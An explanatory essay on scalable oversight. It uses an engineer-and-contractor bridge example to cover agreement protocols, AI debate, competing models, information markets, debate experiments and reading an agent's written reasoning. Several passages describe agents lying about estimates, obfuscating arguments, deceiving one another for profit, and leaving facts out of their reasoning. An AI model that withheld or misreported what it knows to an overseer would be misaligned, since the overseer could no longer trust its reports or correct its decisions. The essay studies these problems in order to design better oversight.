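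In version B of the footbridge, one exchange of estimates solves the engineer's problem. The contractor says 0.7 only after a good test hole result and 0.3 only after a bad one, so she can infer his result from his estimate. If he says 0.7 and her survey is good, her estimate rises from 0.90 to 0.955, the same as if she had read his report.

Agreement does not always pool what two people know, as the two-coin example showed, but Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such cases have probability zero. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong illustrates both points with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that the results match. Both say 1/6 whatever they roll, so they agree at once and learn nothing about each other's rolls. If the dice are slightly uneven, with chances for the six faces ranging from 16.4% to 17.0%, each roll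 leads to a different estimate, so hearing the estimate reveals the roll.

This rarity is little help in practice, because it depends on people stating exact numbers and drawing exact conclusions from them. If the owners of the uneven dice round to whole percentages, at least four of the six rolls lead to the same statement. The review also points out that an ordinary person who hears "70%" may have no idea what the speaker must have seen.

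Another example from the review, adapted here to the bridge, concerns evidence that may overlap. Suppose a crack is as likely as not, and there are two gauges, each right 90% of the time. Two inspectors each read one gauge, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other read. Both see an alarm, so both begin at 90%. When each hears that the other agrees, both move to about 94%, because the other reading may have been independent, and they stop there. If they had also said which gauge they read, they would have ended at 90% if it was the same one and about 99% if it wasn't. So they could learn from each other even though they started with the same estimate, and they still had more to learn after they agreed on 94%.

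All of this assumes that the agent reports honestly. Suppose the safe design for the footbridge is worth 0.40, and the contractor, whose test hole result is bad, privately values the risky design at 0.30. If he tells the engineer "0.7" and she believes him, he expects her to rate the risky design at 0.46, more than the safe design, so he lies and proposes it.

### When conversation is as good as pooling the evidence

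Ideal Bayesians can reach approximate agreement quickly. Frongillo and colleagues describe a protocol by Scott Aaronson in which each person says only whether their estimate is lower than, higher than or close to what an outsider who had heard the conversation so far would expect. The number of messages they need depends on how closely they want to agree, not on how much evidence they have.

Real people and programs are not ideal Bayesians. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption that they are with *conversation calibration*. Each day, two parties, such as a doctor and a predictive model, take turns stating estimates about a new case and then learn the outcome. A party is conversation-calibrated if, at each round, its estimates are right on average within every group of days that share the same estimate from that party and the same previous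 estimate from the other. This is close to applying cross-calibration to every round of a conversation.

The condition forces agreement because the average error falls each time a party substantially changes the estimate. Suppose the engineer says 0.90 and the contractor replies 0.955. If he is calibrated on the days when this happens, the ground is good on 95.5% of them, so his estimate has a lower average squared error than hers by (0.955 − 0.90)², or about 0.003. The error cannot fall below zero, so large changes must eventually stop. By the theorem, over a long enough series of days, the parties come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds.

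The parties can also exchange only the action each thinks best, so a doctor could use such a system without ever stating a probability. The parties stop when each considers the other's suggestion within ε of the best, and the limit becomes 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in the same case.

These guarantees concern agreement and improvement on both parties' first estimates, but they don't show that the final estimate is as good as one based on the pooled evidence. To address this, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) choose a class of predictors that could use both parties' evidence, and ask in *Collaborative Prediction* when a conversation does at least as well as the best predictor in the class.

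The answer is a *weak learning* condition. Whenever some predictor in the joint class does better than a constant estimate, one of the parties must be able to do slightly better than a constant estimate using only their own evidence. The parties must also meet a stricter version of conversation calibration, in which no simple rule based on a party's own evidence could improve the estimates on any group of days.

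To see why this works, suppose the final estimates were worse than some joint predictor's. Then, on some group of days with the same final estimate, the joint predictor would do better than that estimate. By the weak learning condition, one of the parties could also do better using their own evidence, which the stricter calibration requirement rules out.

Linear predictors, which add up a weighted contribution from each piece of evidence, satisfy the condition. In version B, the best estimate from both results is exactly linear, because a good test hole result makes it higher than a bad one does by the same amount, about 0.16, whether the survey is good or bad. The guarantee therefore covers everything the engineer could learn from the contractor. In the two-coin example, the guarantee holds but is not useful, because no linear predictor does better than always predicting one half.

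Collina and colleagues also prove that a conversation can be necessary even for linear predictors. To construct a simple case, suppose the engineer's gauge shows the load on a beam plus an error that only the contractor knows. The load and the error each have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Her first estimate of the load is half the reading. His is always 0 because he can't infer anything about the load from the error alone, so combining their first estimates doesn't improve on hers. But once he hears her estimate, he can double it to get the reading, then subtract the error to get the exact load.

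Their theorem extends to ideal Bayesians who share a correct prior. Whatever that prior, two Bayesians who reach agreement this way are at least as accurate as the best bounded-size linear predictor on their pooled evidence. This guarantee applies much more broadly than the earlier one for substitutes, but it is weaker in each case. For parties who are not Bayesians, it depends on learning the outcomes, so it would not help with a coating that may be rusting the steel out of sight.

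An overseer may care more about choosing well than about accuracy. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) therefore studies when it is possible to efficiently find a communication protocol that is both short and useful for decisions. Trying every short protocol would find the best one, but would take far too much computation.

### Debate

A second agent can supply what the first leaves out, if it has a reason to do so. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a contest in which two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and that AI wins while the other loses.

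In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer a judge's question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports at the start, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever would defeat the other.

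A short debate can settle a question that would take an enormous calculation to check in full. Suppose the judge wants to know how many prime numbers there are below 2^30, which is about a billion. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the counts for the halves is false too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and they repeat the process. After 30 divisions they are arguing about one number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

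Debate is therefore well suited to facts that an agent learned by computing, but private observations are harder to settle this way. Irving and colleagues note that a coin toss can't be usefully debated if nobody reveals the coin. If one contractor says the bearing has a crack and another says it doesn't, the engineer needs a photograph that neither could have faked. If only one of them has been under the deck, the other can't contradict him.

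Debate also relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting can be determined only by experiment. Experiments with human debaters in 2020 revealed one way it can fail, called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater divides an easy question into many hard claims, at least one of which is false. The honest debater knows there is a mistake somewhere but cannot find it.

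*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into claims, and the other, the estimator, only gives each claim a probability. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

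Suppose a contractor's argument that a footbridge is safe consists of 100 claims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Under the old rules, an honest opponent who challenges one claim at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. The new rules let the opponent give every claim a 99% probability of being true. The contractor then has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. He doesn't know where the mistake is either, so 99% is right on average for whichever claim he picks. The argument fails because it needs all 100 claims to be true, and the opponent's probabilities allow for one to be false.

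Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's. The theory assumes that human answers to the small questions at the end are correct.

A suitable argument has to be *stable*, meaning small changes in the probabilities of its claims have little effect on its conclusion. A case based on many overlapping load tests can be stable because it survives some doubt about each test, whereas a proof that fails if any one of 100 claims is false is not. The protocol rejects a true conclusion if the prover can't find a stable argument for it. The stability condition is also hard to state correctly. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities,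 and three of the co-authors found and corrected it.

### Competition and markets for information

Debate gives two AIs opposite goals by design, but competing AIs may already have partly opposed goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who consults several AI models, each with the goal of good treatment but also a bias toward one company's drugs. No model's goals match the doctor's, but if every relevant company has a model, the biases cancel when the models' goals are averaged.

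The general condition is that some weighted sum of the AIs' goals, plus a constant, comes close to the overseer's goals. Suppose two contractors both want what the county wants, but one also privately gains 10 from every replacement and the other privately gains 10 from every choice except replacement. The average of their goals is the county's value plus 5 for every action, so the condition holds exactly.

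Collina and colleagues assume that each provider fixes how its AI will converse, and that the overseer knows this and responds as well as possible. If a single AI that shared her goals could lead her to the best action on the combined evidence, then she also learns that action in any equilibrium among the competing providers, meaning any situation in which no provider can gain by changing its own AI alone. Because this definition considers only changes by one provider at a time, the theorem doesn't rule out providers that collude.

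The overseer can also test all the AIs and then use only the one that serves her best. In equilibrium, she does nearly as well as she would with a single AI that shared her goals, and this result holds without any assumption about how the parties' evidence is related. But she has to measure how well each AI serves her, which is difficult if she never learns the outcomes.

Collina and colleagues tested how easily the main condition holds by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then repeating this with up to 100 rewordings of its instructions. The best weighted combination of the reworded versions was much closer to the original judgements than any single version was. They found the same pattern with movie ratings and with people's answers to opinion surveys.

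A market could instead pay for each piece of information. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. In the proposed Information Bazaar, a language model inspects the information for the buyer and decides whether to buy it.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that inspection alone can reward a seller for leaving things out. In the bridge example, using the paper's numbers, the engineer gives a crack a probability of 10%. The contractor has a photograph of a dark line on the bearing, which would raise her probability to 40%. He also has a close-up showing that the line is probably rust, which would lower it to 20%. Suppose that, after seeing information, she values it by how much she then expects it to improve the logarithmic score of her forecast. The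 photograph alone is worth 0.31 to her and the two together are worth 0.04, so he sells her only the photograph.

Their *recursive inspection protocol* lets the inspecting model buy further information before it decides what to buy. Another seller could offer the close-up at that stage. The buyer must keep everything the model learns along the way. In their example, someone learns that a legume is toxic, and then that boiling removes the toxin. If the person uses the second fact only to decide which facts to buy, and no longer has it when choosing a meal, they will avoid a safe meal.

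A theorem shows that, before seeing the offers, a Bayesian buyer expects to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that uses only information the buyer has paid for. The theorem is about how to buy information, so it doesn't ensure that anyone will offer the fact that matters.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a different scheme for training AI. Copies of the same model take turns adding information until none expects to gain by adding more. The overseer then rewards each copy according to how much its contribution improved her decision, given everything she has heard. In equilibrium, the first copy says something that no later copy can gain by answering, and the others stay silent.

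This first statement may not be the most useful one. Suppose a cheap fact shows that the engineer should replace the bearing. A second cheap fact seems to refute it, and only an analysis costing 100 would show that the refutation is wrong. No copy will pay for the analysis, so the first copy keeps the useful fact to itself. The overseer then makes the wrong decision, although every copy knew the right one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to find a limit on such losses based on the cost of defending the truth, but have not yet proved one.

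### Experiments with less-informed judges

Researchers usually test these ideas by letting the debaters see something the judge can't. Irving and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few pixels chosen at random. Two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest program could choose which ones to show.

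| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

For these results, the dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its story during the debate, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%. The remaining errors show how rules about evidence can favor a lie. The dishonest program often passed off a 5 as an 8, probably because the rules allowed the programs to reveal only pixels with ink. The honest program could not point to a blank space where an 8 would have a line.

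Later studies used text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) had people debate questions about stories that the judge could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single expert, who argued for the correct answer in half of the cases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Debate raised accuracy from 60% without help to 88% for human judges, and from 48% to 76% for weaker language models acting as judges.

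The judge in those studies lacked a text, and debate seems to help less reliably when the judge lacks a skill instead. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared both situations. When the debaters had a text that the judge did not, debate led to more accurate answers than the judge gave alone. When the judge and debaters had the same material but the debaters were more capable, the results were mixed. A quotation from a hidden text gives the judge something to check, but a step in a difficult argument may not.

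All of these models are old, but experiments with more recent agents suggest that the incentive to withhold information still matters. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), AI agents could post public comments while competing for profits over several rounds. They withheld more information and deceived each other more as the structure of the information became more complex. They were most guarded and deceptive in the first round and much more truthful in later ones, especially when the truth could no longer reduce their profits. Instructing the agents to act strategically had little effect on how they communicated. The comments did not affect how well the agents' information was combined.

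### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. An overseer who reads this reasoning may learn what the agent has observed and worked out, without having to ask the right question. Similarly, if the contractor kept a notebook while he inspected the bridge, the engineer could read it before rating his proposal.

The notebook helps only if he writes down what matters and doesn't tailor his notes to her. If his fee depends on the rating she gives after reading it, he has the same reason to leave out the crack as he had to hide the photograph. A model can also leave out a fact without trying to hide it, if it can work out what to do without writing the fact down.

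An incomplete notebook can make some of the engineer's ratings less accurate. Suppose the contractor inspects all 68 bridges with quiet gauges and finds cracks in 4, but records only half of them. The engineer then reads 66 notebooks that mention no crack, and 2 of those bridges have one. If she knows how often he leaves a crack out, she rates repainting at 9.1 on all 66. Repainting is really worth −20 on the 2 cracked bridges, so her original rating of 8.2 was slightly closer to the truth for them.

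The overseer can't learn what the contractor knows just by watching what he does. A contractor who wants a high rating proposes repainting all 66 bridges, so his proposals don't show which 2 are cracked.

If developers stopped rewarding models for how their reasoning looks, models would have one less incentive to leave things out. But a more capable model might still write down less of what the overseer needs to know, if it can solve harder problems without writing out the steps.
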